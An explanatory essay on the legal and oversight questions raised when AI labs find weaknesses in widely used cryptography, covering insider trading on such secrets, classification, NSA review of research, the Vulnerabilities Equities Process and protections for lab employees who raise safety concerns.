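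Commodity markets have traditionally tolerated trading on private knowledge. A grain merchant knows its own orders before anyone else does and uses futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) to protect itself against price changes. If it had to publish the orders first, the market would be of little use to it. So when the CFTC borrowed the wording of Rule 10b-5 for its own Rule 180.1 in 2011, it said the case law on Rule 10b-5 would guide it but not control it. Under Rule 180.1, nobody has to reveal what they know merely because it would move the price, but people may not trade on information they obtained by deception or used in breach of a duty. The rule covers ordinary sales of a commodity as well as futures and swaps, which are contracts whose payments depend on a price or event.

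In 2010 Congress passed a stricter rule for federal employees. Lawyers call it the Eddie Murphy rule, after the 1983 film *Trading Places*, in which the villains try to trade on a stolen government crop report. An official who learns something through the job that could affect a commodity's price may not use it for personal gain in futures, options or swaps until the government has released it. Related clauses cover an official who passes the information on for gain, anyone who knowingly trades on such a tip, and anyone who steals government information to trade on it. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove who was deceived. But the rule doesn't cover ordinary sales of the commodity itself, such as an official selling actual bitcoin.

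The STOCK Act of 2012 extended the Eddie Murphy rule to members of Congress, their staff and the courts. It also settled an old doubt about whether legislators owe a duty under the securities laws. Both they and executive-branch employees do, according to *Warner, Schiff Call for Investigation Into Misuse of Insider Information* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. Members and senior officials must report trades in stocks and similar assets worth more than $1,000 within 45 days. Separate ethics rules bar executive-branch staff from using nonpublic information in any financial transaction, whatever the asset, but the usual penalty is workplace discipline.

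### When a secret isn't property

Prosecutors often add a charge of wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum under the Commodity Exchange Act. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, so the secret has to count as somebody's property. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's unpublished stock-market column was property. Two appeals decisions in New York, where prosecutors bring many of these cases, have since narrowed which secrets qualify.

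David Blaszczak, a consultant who had worked at the agency that runs Medicare, learned of cuts to Medicare payments from a contact there before they were announced. He told a hedge fund, which bet against the affected companies. A jury convicted him, the contact and two fund employees of offences that included wire fraud. In 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case, the appeals court decided that the agency's unannounced plans were neither property nor a "thing of value", because the agency used them to regulate rather than to make money.

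Nathaniel Chastain, an employee of the online marketplace OpenSea, chose which digital collectibles its home page would feature. He bought them before they were featured and sold them after the publicity raised their price. The same court threw out his conviction in 2025 because the trial judge had let jurors convict even if the information had no commercial value to OpenSea.

A discovery about encryption doesn't fit neatly into either category. The NSA's knowledge of a weak cipher is valuable for spying and for protecting government networks, but *Blaszczak* suggests that this kind of public purpose isn't enough to make the knowledge property. A lab has a better claim that the discovery is its property, since it paid for the computing and the result shows how strong its model is. The defence would answer that the lab doesn't sell attacks on ciphers and gave the finding to the government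 for free.

### An $800,000 trade

Suppose someone learns in November that AI labs have weakened the kind of cryptography bitcoin uses, and that the NSA will issue a warning on 2 December. (Officials haven't confirmed that the findings concern bitcoin's curve.) The person sells 100 bitcoin short at $59,000, which means selling coins they don't own and hoping to buy them back for less. They buy the coins back at $51,000 the day after the warning. These are roughly the prices CBS News reported. The gain is 100 × ($59,000 − $51,000) = $800,000, before fees and borrowing costs. Someone who waited until Saturday, when the price had fallen further, would have made nearly twice as much.

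A trader would usually make the bet either by selling bitcoin futures (20 standard contracts on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange would cover 100 coins) or by borrowing 100 coins and selling them. For officials, whether the trade is illegal depends on which method they use.

| Trader | Owes a duty to | Futures | Borrowed coins | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | The lab | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | The news didn't matter to bitcoin |
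| Engineer at a briefed company | The employer, perhaps also the lab | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | The promise was to keep quiet, not to stay out of the market |
| NSA official | The US government | Illegal | Probably illegal, and a breach of ethics rules | Government secrets aren't property |
| Congressional aide | Congress and the public | Illegal | Unclear, but a breach of ethics rules | The STOCK Act's duty concerns securities |
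| Stranger who overhears | Nobody | Probably legal | Probably legal | No duty |

The lab employee is in O'Hagan's position. Employees promise to protect their employer's secrets, and trading on one for themselves deceives the employer under Rule 180.1. The defence would say the information wasn't material, especially if the employee knew about a weakness in RSA, which bitcoin doesn't use for its signatures. But the employee in this example also knows the date of the warning, and any trader would want to know that the NSA was about to cast doubt on widely used encryption, even without the technical details.

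The case against the engineer is a little harder to make. The employer's secrets now include another company's, and the engineer's promise may be a line in a contract between the two companies that the engineer never read. Cuban's argument would come up, and the CFTC has no counterpart to the SEC rule that treats a promise of confidentiality as enough to create a duty. But most large technology companies separately forbid staff to profit from confidential information, and a broad policy of that kind was a major reason Panuwat lost.

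If the NSA official uses futures, the Eddie Murphy rule applies directly. If the official sells borrowed coins, prosecutors have to rely on Rule 180.1 and argue that the official deceived the government by secretly using its information. The official would reply that the Supreme Court in *O'Hagan* compared misappropriation to embezzlement, and that under *Blaszczak* the information wasn't property that could be embezzled. I expect this reply to fail, because Rule 180.1 forbids deception and doesn't mention property, but no appeals court has directly decided the question.

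The congressional aide faces the same legal risk when trading futures. The STOCK Act declares a duty for securities law, so in a case about borrowed coins, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court to extend that duty to commodities. Gathering evidence would also be harder. After a suspected leak about Medicare payments in 2013, the SEC subpoenaed a House committee and one of its aides, and the House fought the subpoenas in court, arguing that the Constitution protects legislative work from such inquiries.

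In the United States, at least, a stranger who overhears a secret by chance may be allowed to trade on it. In 1981 Barry Switzer, a college football coach, overheard an executive discussing a company's sale at a track meet. He and his friends bought shares, and a judge ruled in 1984 that they had done nothing illegal, since the executive had not meant to tip anyone. Family members are treated differently. Tyler Loudon overheard his wife, who handled acquisitions for BP, working on a deal at home, and made $1.76 million by trading on it. The trading was illegal because spouses owe each other a duty of trust, and he pleaded guilty in 2024. A stranger isn't protected either if the aide deliberately gives them the secret as a favour. Somebody who read the NSA's list of algorithms on 2 December, drew the same conclusion as Filippo Valsorda, and sold bitcoin at once was trading on public information.

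A trader who broke these rules would face up to ten years in prison for each offence under the Commodity Exchange Act. The CFTC could also recover the $800,000 and seek a civil penalty of three times that amount.

### When the lab itself trades

The table doesn't cover the lab that makes the discovery. If a lab finds that a cipher is weak and sells bitcoin short before publishing, it's using its own information and has deceived no source. Something similar happened in the stock market in 2016, when the security firm MedSec found flaws in pacemakers and other heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to the short seller Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet against the shares, published a report on the flaws, and shared the profits with MedSec. The shares fell about 5% that day. St. Jude sued for defamation, but the SEC brought no insider-trading case.

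No public evidence suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI did anything similar, and either would have risked its relationship with the government for a sum that is tiny compared with its revenue. Trading might also have been illegal. The two labs planned the disclosure with officials, so its date was partly the government's secret, and a lab that had promised to protect that secret could have misappropriated it by trading on it. But US law has no simple rule against a lab profiting from the harm its own discovery will do to other people's assets.

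### The 2026 prosecutions

In 2026, prosecutors tested how far commodity law reaches, mainly on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. The case closest to the NSA official's is that of Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who helped plan the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he opened an account on the prediction market Polymarket on 26 December, bet about $33,000 that US forces would be in Venezuela or Maduro out of power by the end of January, and made $409,881. He then allegedly asked Polymarket to delete the account. He had signed agreements never to "divulge, publish, or reveal" secrets about military operations, so he too had promised not to disclose information.

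The indictment, unsealed in April, has three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act, plus one of wire fraud and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction. The CFTC filed its own case, its first over insider trading in contracts of this kind, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). Jay Clayton announced the criminal charges as US attorney in Manhattan. He is now the Director of National Intelligence and oversees many of the officials who hold comparable secrets.

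Van Dyke asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that a bet on a president's capture is not a swap. If he is right, the commodity charges may fail, because the Eddie Murphy rule covers only futures, options and swaps. Prosecutors replied that the contracts were "inherently economic" and met even the test that one federal appeals court had applied, as *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reported in October. The judge left the question for the trial, which was due to open on 7 December (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). A ruling for Van Dyke would help an official who bet on a prediction market that the NSA would issue a warning by a certain date, but not our NSA official, because the rule plainly covers bitcoin futures.

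The closest case for lab employees is that of Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, using an account called AlphaRaccoon, and made about $1.2 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, the bets drew on Google's confidential "Year in Search" data. Google's share price hardly depends on which name people searched for most, so the secret mattered to the betting market but not much to Google's shareholders. A cipher weakness could likewise matter to a market without mattering much to the shareholders of the company keeping it secret. Lawyers at the firm Akin think the case may also clarify whether the Commodity Exchange Act covers trades made from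 abroad (Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*), which matters to labs with staff in several countries.

The charges against two former engineers at the brokerage Robinhood look most like the bitcoin trade. In September prosecutors accused Hefu Chai and Huaisong Xiang of learning which cryptocurrencies Robinhood was about to list and betting on them through perpetual futures, which have no end date, on an exchange called Hyperliquid. Each allegedly made more than $50,000 (The Block, *DOJ charges Robinhood former engineers with front-running crypto listings on Hyperliquid* (2026)). In the similar Coinbase case of 2022, a former employee pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud (Gilbert, *Coinbase Ex-Employee Pleads Guilty to Insider Trading*). The Robinhood engineers also face a commodity charge, which would survive even if a court found that the listing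 plans weren't property.

Prosecutors also still bring cases over ordinary share trading. The Justice Department's *Two Auto Engineers Charged With Insider Trading* describes two Volkswagen engineers who allegedly made more than $300,000 from confidential news of their employer's joint venture with the electric-car maker Rivian. Many defendants are now engineers, who are also the usual recipients of AI briefings.

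### Trades before government announcements

Members of Congress were already worried that officials, or people who knew them, were trading on government secrets. On 30 March more than 40 lawmakers asked the CFTC and the federal ethics office to remind government employees that the law forbids them to use inside information on prediction markets (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, 40+ Lawmakers Push Regulators to Address Illegal Insider Trading*, 2026). On 2 April Senators Warner and Schiff asked the SEC and the Pentagon's inspector general about share trades made shortly before announcements on tariffs and the war with Iran.

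Senators Whitehouse and Warren gave the largest figures in a letter to the CFTC on 9 April (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They wrote that traders had bet about $500 million on oil futures minutes before President Trump announced talks with Iran on 23 March, and about $950 million on falling prices in the hours before the 7 April ceasefire, after which oil dropped about 15%. The senators asked whether the CFTC was investigating and how it would enforce the Eddie Murphy rule.

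Good timing alone proves little, because traders place huge oil bets every day during a war and reporters don't write about the ones that lose. But the senators mentioned in their letter an anonymous trader who had made more than $400,000 on Maduro's fall, and two weeks later prosecutors charged Van Dyke. Kalshi, another prediction market, has since said that a federally employed teleprompter operator appears to have made about $90,000 by betting on the president's speeches, according to Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*. In November Senators Warren and Merkley questioned the White House about its safeguards after the CFTC settled with a former aide over Kalshi trades (Basis Desk's *Warren, Merkley Press White House Over Kalshi Trading* (2026)).

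In October 2025, someone placed large bets against cryptocurrencies minutes before President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and made $192 million, UnHerd (2025) reported. People immediately suspected an official, but the timing was the main evidence.

By 5 December, nobody had publicly reported unusual trading ahead of the encryption warning. Bitcoin was weak beforehand for ordinary reasons. It was already below $60,000 on the Wednesday because of worries about interest rates and withdrawals from bitcoin funds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Unusual security alert sends crypto plunging*. Those withdrawals reached a record $6.2 billion in November, according to the commentator Mark Moss, cited in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain* (2026). Rumours about AI and encryption were also public by then, and anyone could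 sell because of them.

The morning after the warning, about 300 bitcoin, worth $17.3 million, moved out of six addresses that had been dormant for about 17 years. Nobody knows who owns the addresses or whether the coins were sold. Because the warning was already public, a nervous early owner is a more likely explanation than an insider, especially since the oldest coins tend to have public keys that anyone can see.

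The silence is only weak evidence that nobody traded. Van Dyke's bets stood out because few people were betting on Venezuela and Polymarket's trades are visible to all. A $5.9 million short position would be hard to spot among the tens of billions of dollars of bitcoin traded on a normal day. Some people had known about the findings for months, so they could also have spread out their sales.

### Why ban it at all

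One reason for the ban is fairness. In the 1960s the SEC and the courts argued that everyone who buys on a public market should have roughly equal access to important information. The Supreme Court moved away from this view in *Chiarella*, and since *O'Hagan* American law has mostly protected inside information as the property of its source. European Union law is closer to the equal-access view. Its rules on crypto-assets forbid anyone to trade on information they know, or ought to know, is inside information, so a stranger who overhears a briefing could be liable for a trade on a European exchange.

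The property view lets analysts profit from hard work and gives companies a reason to make discoveries, but it produces strange results for dangerous capabilities. Bitcoin holders had the most to lose from a weak curve, yet under the property view they have no claim, because the lab owned the finding. If the lab had let a favoured fund trade on the secret, it would have deceived nobody under this view, though few non-lawyers would find that acceptable.

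Henry Manne, a law professor, made the best-known case against any ban in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). He argued that insiders who trade push the price towards its true value, and that whoever is on the other side would probably have traded that day anyway. Lisa Meulbroek found some evidence for the first point in 1992. On days when insiders made illegal trades that the SEC had identified, share prices moved about 3% on average, and nearly half of the rise in targets' shares before a takeover announcement came on those days. But Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found in 2002, comparing 103 countries, that companies could raise money more cheaply after a country's first prosecution for insider trading. Merely passing a law made no clear difference. Investors seem to demand a higher return when they expect to lose to insiders, a cost that Manne's argument leaves out.

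In the encryption case, bitcoin was overpriced all autumn, and people who bought it in November would have paid a fairer price if those who knew had been selling since the summer. But a short sale of 100 coins is far too small to move the market, so the trader would make $800,000 without making the price more accurate. Sales large enough to move the price would alert foreign governments that somebody knew something, months before ordinary people received any advice on what to do.

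Trading also gives people who hold a secret a financial stake in how it is disclosed. On 2 December, officials were choosing between an alarming announcement and a reassuring one. An official who had bet against bitcoin would have gained from the first and lost from the second.

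## Classified briefings and who can check them

Only people who know a secret can judge how officials are handling it, and when the secret is classified, the executive branch chooses most of those people. Neither the labs nor the government has said whether the encryption findings are classified. A lab might sue a company executive who talked about them if they aren't, but if they are, the executive could go to prison, because a 1950 law makes it a crime to reveal classified information about codes and ciphers.

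### How a briefing works

President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 still sets the rules for classified information, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors classification across the government. The order, printed in full in the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*, lets a person see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (given them a clearance), they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need to know that particular information. The need must come from "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer at Cloudflare with a top-secret clearance therefore has no general right to read the NSA's files, and an official who briefs the engineer has to treat repairing Cloudflare's network as government business.

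A full clearance can take months, and most engineers who could make repairs don't have one. Agencies sometimes clear people for a single meeting instead. Reuters reported that in April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances so they could go to more than 40 field offices for a secret video conference about who was attacking their websites. The standard nondisclosure agreement has no end date, so someone who attends one such meeting can still violate it by disclosing what they heard thirty years later.

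In an emergency, an agency head can brief people who have no clearance if this is necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and the information stays classified. Officials who had just announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" would have had difficulty using this rule to brief people about a weak cipher.

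A classified briefing can leave the recipient unable to act. A bank executive who learns that certain servers are at risk may not be allowed to tell the person who runs them. Agencies avoid this problem by writing a second, unclassified version that recipients can pass on, usually an instruction without the reason for it. The NSA's December guidance closely resembled this.

### What Congress hears

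Members of Congress are eligible to see classified information without a clearance because they are elected, but their staff need clearances. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees, which have about 40 members between them, "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities.

Covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad, is an exception. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice of it to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give written reasons and reconsider the restriction after 180 days.

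Presidents have stretched the exception. From 2001, the Bush administration told mainly these eight about the NSA's warrantless surveillance of Americans' international calls. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2006 that this appeared inconsistent with the law, because the programme seemed to be intelligence collection rather than covert action.

When so few people are briefed, they have little chance to check what they are told. After hearing about the surveillance in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, because no one on his staff was allowed to know enough to type the letter. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting anyone. He put a sealed copy in a safe, and the letter became public more than two years later. A senator briefed alone on an attack against elliptic-curve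 cryptography would find the briefing even harder to check, because only a few hundred people in the world could tell whether it was right.

It is also debatable whether a lab's report is an "intelligence activity." It is one if the NSA plans to use the weakness against a foreign target, but if the agency only passes on the warning and tells ministries to change their ciphers, its lawyers could call that security work. Nobody has said publicly whether the intelligence committees heard about the encryption findings before 2 December.

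Legislators who are briefed can question officials in closed hearings, withhold funding, or add instructions to the secret part of the annual intelligence bill. They can't consult an outside cryptographer about the problem. To pass a law, they have to persuade colleagues to vote for it without telling most of them why it is needed.

Some insiders still speak publicly, but only in a limited way. At a public hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official later gave a milder account, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that the model had identified certain flaws within hours in a test Anthropic ran with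 the intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and the public had no way to tell which account was accurate.

The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in the course of their work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that prosecutors could not question him about the reading, but that the protection didn't cover his arranging for a private publisher to print the papers. The House or Senate can still punish its members, even by expelling them.

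An intelligence committee can also formally vote to publish a secret, and if the president objects, the full chamber decides. The House committee first used its version of this process in 2018, to release a memo about FBI surveillance that President Trump wanted released. Neither chamber appears to have ever published a secret over a president's objection.

### Can officials classify a lab's discovery?

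The government probably can't classify the discovery while it exists only on the lab's computers. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. Cryptology is on the list of subjects that qualify, but a lab that pays for its own research owns the result. Although the order doesn't define "control", it would be strange to read it as giving the NSA control of a theorem just because the agency asked someone to keep quiet about it.

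Once the lab sends the NSA a report, officials can classify the agency's copy, which is in government hands, and anything its analysts add, which is government work. In theory, the lab may still publish its own original. But its researchers may have attended classified meetings about the finding, and they would have to show that every sentence in their paper came from their own work.

A government contract can weaken the lab's position further. If a contractor or grantee believes that something it has produced needs to be classified, it must protect the information and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all won Pentagon contracts in 2025, so a dispute might depend on whether a contract covered the research.

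The order also requires officials to set a date for releasing what they classify, normally within ten years and at most 25. They may not classify something to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Anyone authorised to see the information can challenge its status and appeal to a panel of senior officials. People without access can ask for a declassification review and appeal to the same panel, whose procedures ISOO reformed in August 2026. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and an outsider who doesn't know what a document contains will struggle to argue that it is harmless.

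Nuclear weapons come under a much stricter law. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) recounts how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. This category covers information about designing and making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thinks of it, which is why people call it "born secret". The executive order does not change this law. If a lab's model worked out an unpublished part of a bomb design, the answer would be secret as soon as the model produced it.

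In 1979 the government went to court under this rule to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and factory tours. A federal judge blocked the article in March, reasoning that wrongly blocking it would damage free speech but wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war. In September a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that covered similar ground. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

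Congress restricts the publication of nuclear weapon designs but has passed no similar law for ciphers. It would do more damage there, because students look for weaknesses in ciphers as coursework, while very few people stumble on a bomb design. The Progressive case also suggests that such a law would fail when it mattered most, because the injunction against the magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb lasted only until a second person published the same idea. Anthropic and OpenAI have already found weaknesses independently of each other.

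The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private ideas, but only when an inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office can show the application to defence agencies, and if they consider publication dangerous, it orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no ownership stake in it. An order lasts a year and is renewable, and about 6,000 are in force. An inventor who breaks one can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation.

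In 1978 the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders against George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and a group in Seattle that had invented a cheap voice scrambler. It withdrew both within months after a public outcry. In 1987 it ordered three Israeli researchers to keep secret a method of proving one's identity without revealing a secret, though they had already lectured on it in several countries. That order did not last either.

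A lab could avoid the Act by not applying for a patent, and it would have little reason to patent a way of breaking ciphers.

### When the NSA reviewed academic papers

*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) covers invention secrecy, nuclear data and cryptography. By 1980 the NSA had spent three years arguing with academics about what they could publish.

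The dispute began over a 1977 symposium for which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had scheduled several important papers on powerful new encryption schemes (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). That July, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the institute as a private member to warn that such papers might break the rules on exporting weapons technology. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers were worried and advised Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, to present his students' papers himself, which he did. The next year, the Justice Department privately concluded that using the export rules this way would violate the right to free speech.

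The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. At his request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system, with only Davida dissenting. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA, and could still publish against the committee's advice.

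The scheme did little to slow academic cryptography, which grew enormously over the following decade. It had more effect on companies. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. The NSA asked the company not to publish, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. Someone who had received the paper for review passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

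### What the NSA is weighing now

Reuters reported on 6 December 2026 that the NSA was considering much stronger controls on AI companies. Two unnamed sources described three ideas, according to Geo News' republished Reuters story, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). People in the industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have started to limit this ability. The sources said the NSA had already shown its proposals to the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

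| | Voluntary review, 1981 | Proposals reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the research | Anyone | For sensitive work, people with US clearances |
| What the NSA sees first | Finished manuscripts | Significant findings |
| If the researcher disagrees | An advisory committee with a majority from outside the NSA, then the author's own choice | Unknown |
| Can outsiders read the terms? | Yes | No |

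The clearance proposal is the biggest departure from usual practice, because governments often require clearances for secret work they commission but rarely for theoretical science that a company does for itself. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might find their own work classified and lose access to it. Losing access would also make it hard for them to challenge the decision, since they would no longer be authorised holders.

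Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the government's role, telling a podcast that code-breaking was "a little bit of special case" and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". But Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry heavyweights and independent experts insist such controls would hurt national security. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would carry on regardless. One of the sources said the pause had by then delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

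The case for a first look is stronger than the case for clearances. The labs told the NSA about their results without being required to, but a rule would also cover a less willing lab. Such a rule would be easier to accept with the safeguards of 1981, when the NSA could make requests but authors could refuse them. Those authors were scattered across dozens of universities, though, and the NSA had little hold over them. Today the work is concentrated in a few companies that need export licences, government contracts and permission to sell their models, so the government's hold over them is much closer to its hold over Xerox than to its hold over Hellman.

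### Deciding whether to keep a flaw

When the government learns of a flaw, it can have the flaw fixed or use it to spy. US agencies decide which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under its charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), they should disclose flaws unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them.

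An agency that obtains a new and unpublished flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. Their experts discuss it, and a board from ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary. Members weigh how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, how much harm it could do, and how useful it is for intelligence. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders within a year. The first published figures showed that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten they had earlier decided to keep, but not how many the government was still holding.

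The charter has large exceptions. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign or private partners can restrict what happens to a flaw. The originating agency reports those cases only to the board's chair and tells the other members only how many there are. The details are in a classified annex. Flaws that researchers intend to publish quickly also stay outside the process.

A lab's report could enter the process, since the charter covers flaws that the government "obtains knowledge of" and not just those it finds. But if the lab shared its finding under a confidentiality agreement, as a lab naturally would, the exception for private partners might apply. Soghoian thinks the process probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography, but the charter does mention weaknesses in cryptographic functions that the NSA has approved. An agency that finds one must report it to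 the NSA, which then submits it. So a flaw in an approved curve might well be covered, but the NSA would present the case to the board. No official has said whether the encryption findings went through the process.

President Trump's June order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with help from the NSA and CISA, where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order has no provision on whether flaws that reach the clearinghouse must go to the equities board, or whether the NSA may use them in the meantime, which would matter to a company deciding whether to take part.

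### Breaking codes and protecting them

Rob Joyce, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator when it published the charter, defended keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him as writing that the government needed them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". This argument is serious because a government that disclosed every flaw would lose much of its ability to watch foreign armies and terrorists, and other governments would not follow its example.

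The risk of this secrecy became clear in 2017. The NSA had reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before someone stole the tool it used. Microsoft issued a patch in March, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

The NSA's record on ciphers is mixed. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful method of attack while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. The NSA already knew the method and asked IBM to keep it secret. IBM made the cipher resistant to the attack and said nothing for about twenty years, until after two Israeli academics had found and published the method. Users of other ciphers, many of which were weak against the attack, were not warned.

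In a later and worse episode, the NSA promoted a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST standardised in 2006. The following year two researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a key for predicting its output. Documents leaked in 2013 described NSA efforts to influence commercial cryptography, and NIST dropped the generator in 2014 (Hinchcliffe, *The New Crypto Wars*, 2026). A deliberate weakness in NIST's elliptic curves now seems less likely, because in October 2026 Anthropic used Claude to trace the unexplained numbers behind them to an ordinary random-number generator started from a clock.

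In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive staff in 2016. It argues that people who break systems understand best how to protect them, and December's warning is some evidence for this, since few other agencies could have judged the labs' findings. But Soghoian writes that if the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use, earlier disclosure could have spared the world a rushed change of encryption. He thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should help make such decisions.

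The agency replied to its critics on 8 December, saying it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was protecting AI companies from foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptographic research, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. The threat from spies is real and a good reason to guard the labs, but guarding them doesn't resolve the complaint that the agency advising them on what to keep secret also has a use for that information.

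### Dissent from inside

If neither Congress nor the courts can see much, oversight depends heavily on insiders who object. An intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has a week to send it to the intelligence committees. The law forbids retaliation against employees who use this route, but does not protect those who give classified information to a newspaper.

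Employees of private labs have patchier protection. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These staff may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The law covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer who saw an alarming test result might not qualify. It also doesn't protect someone for telling a journalist or an outside testing organisation.

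That last gap may matter in the dispute at OpenAI, which announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement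 about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that holds dangerous findings needs rules about who may share them, and someone can break those rules while doing useful work. OpenAI has published neither the messages nor the policy, so outsiders can't weigh the two accounts. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may deter other employees from contacting evaluators, because employees now know they can be dismissed for it and can't tell exactly what is allowed.

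In late November, more than two dozen anonymous sources described arguments inside Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and some wanted training of new models to stop entirely. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

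These warnings are hard to assess because nobody outside the companies has examined the models and the sources chose what to reveal. But they were the public's best information about systems the companies may never sell. Mills says one idea under discussion is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Customers and independent researchers then could not find out what the models can do, and staff would be almost the only people able to object.

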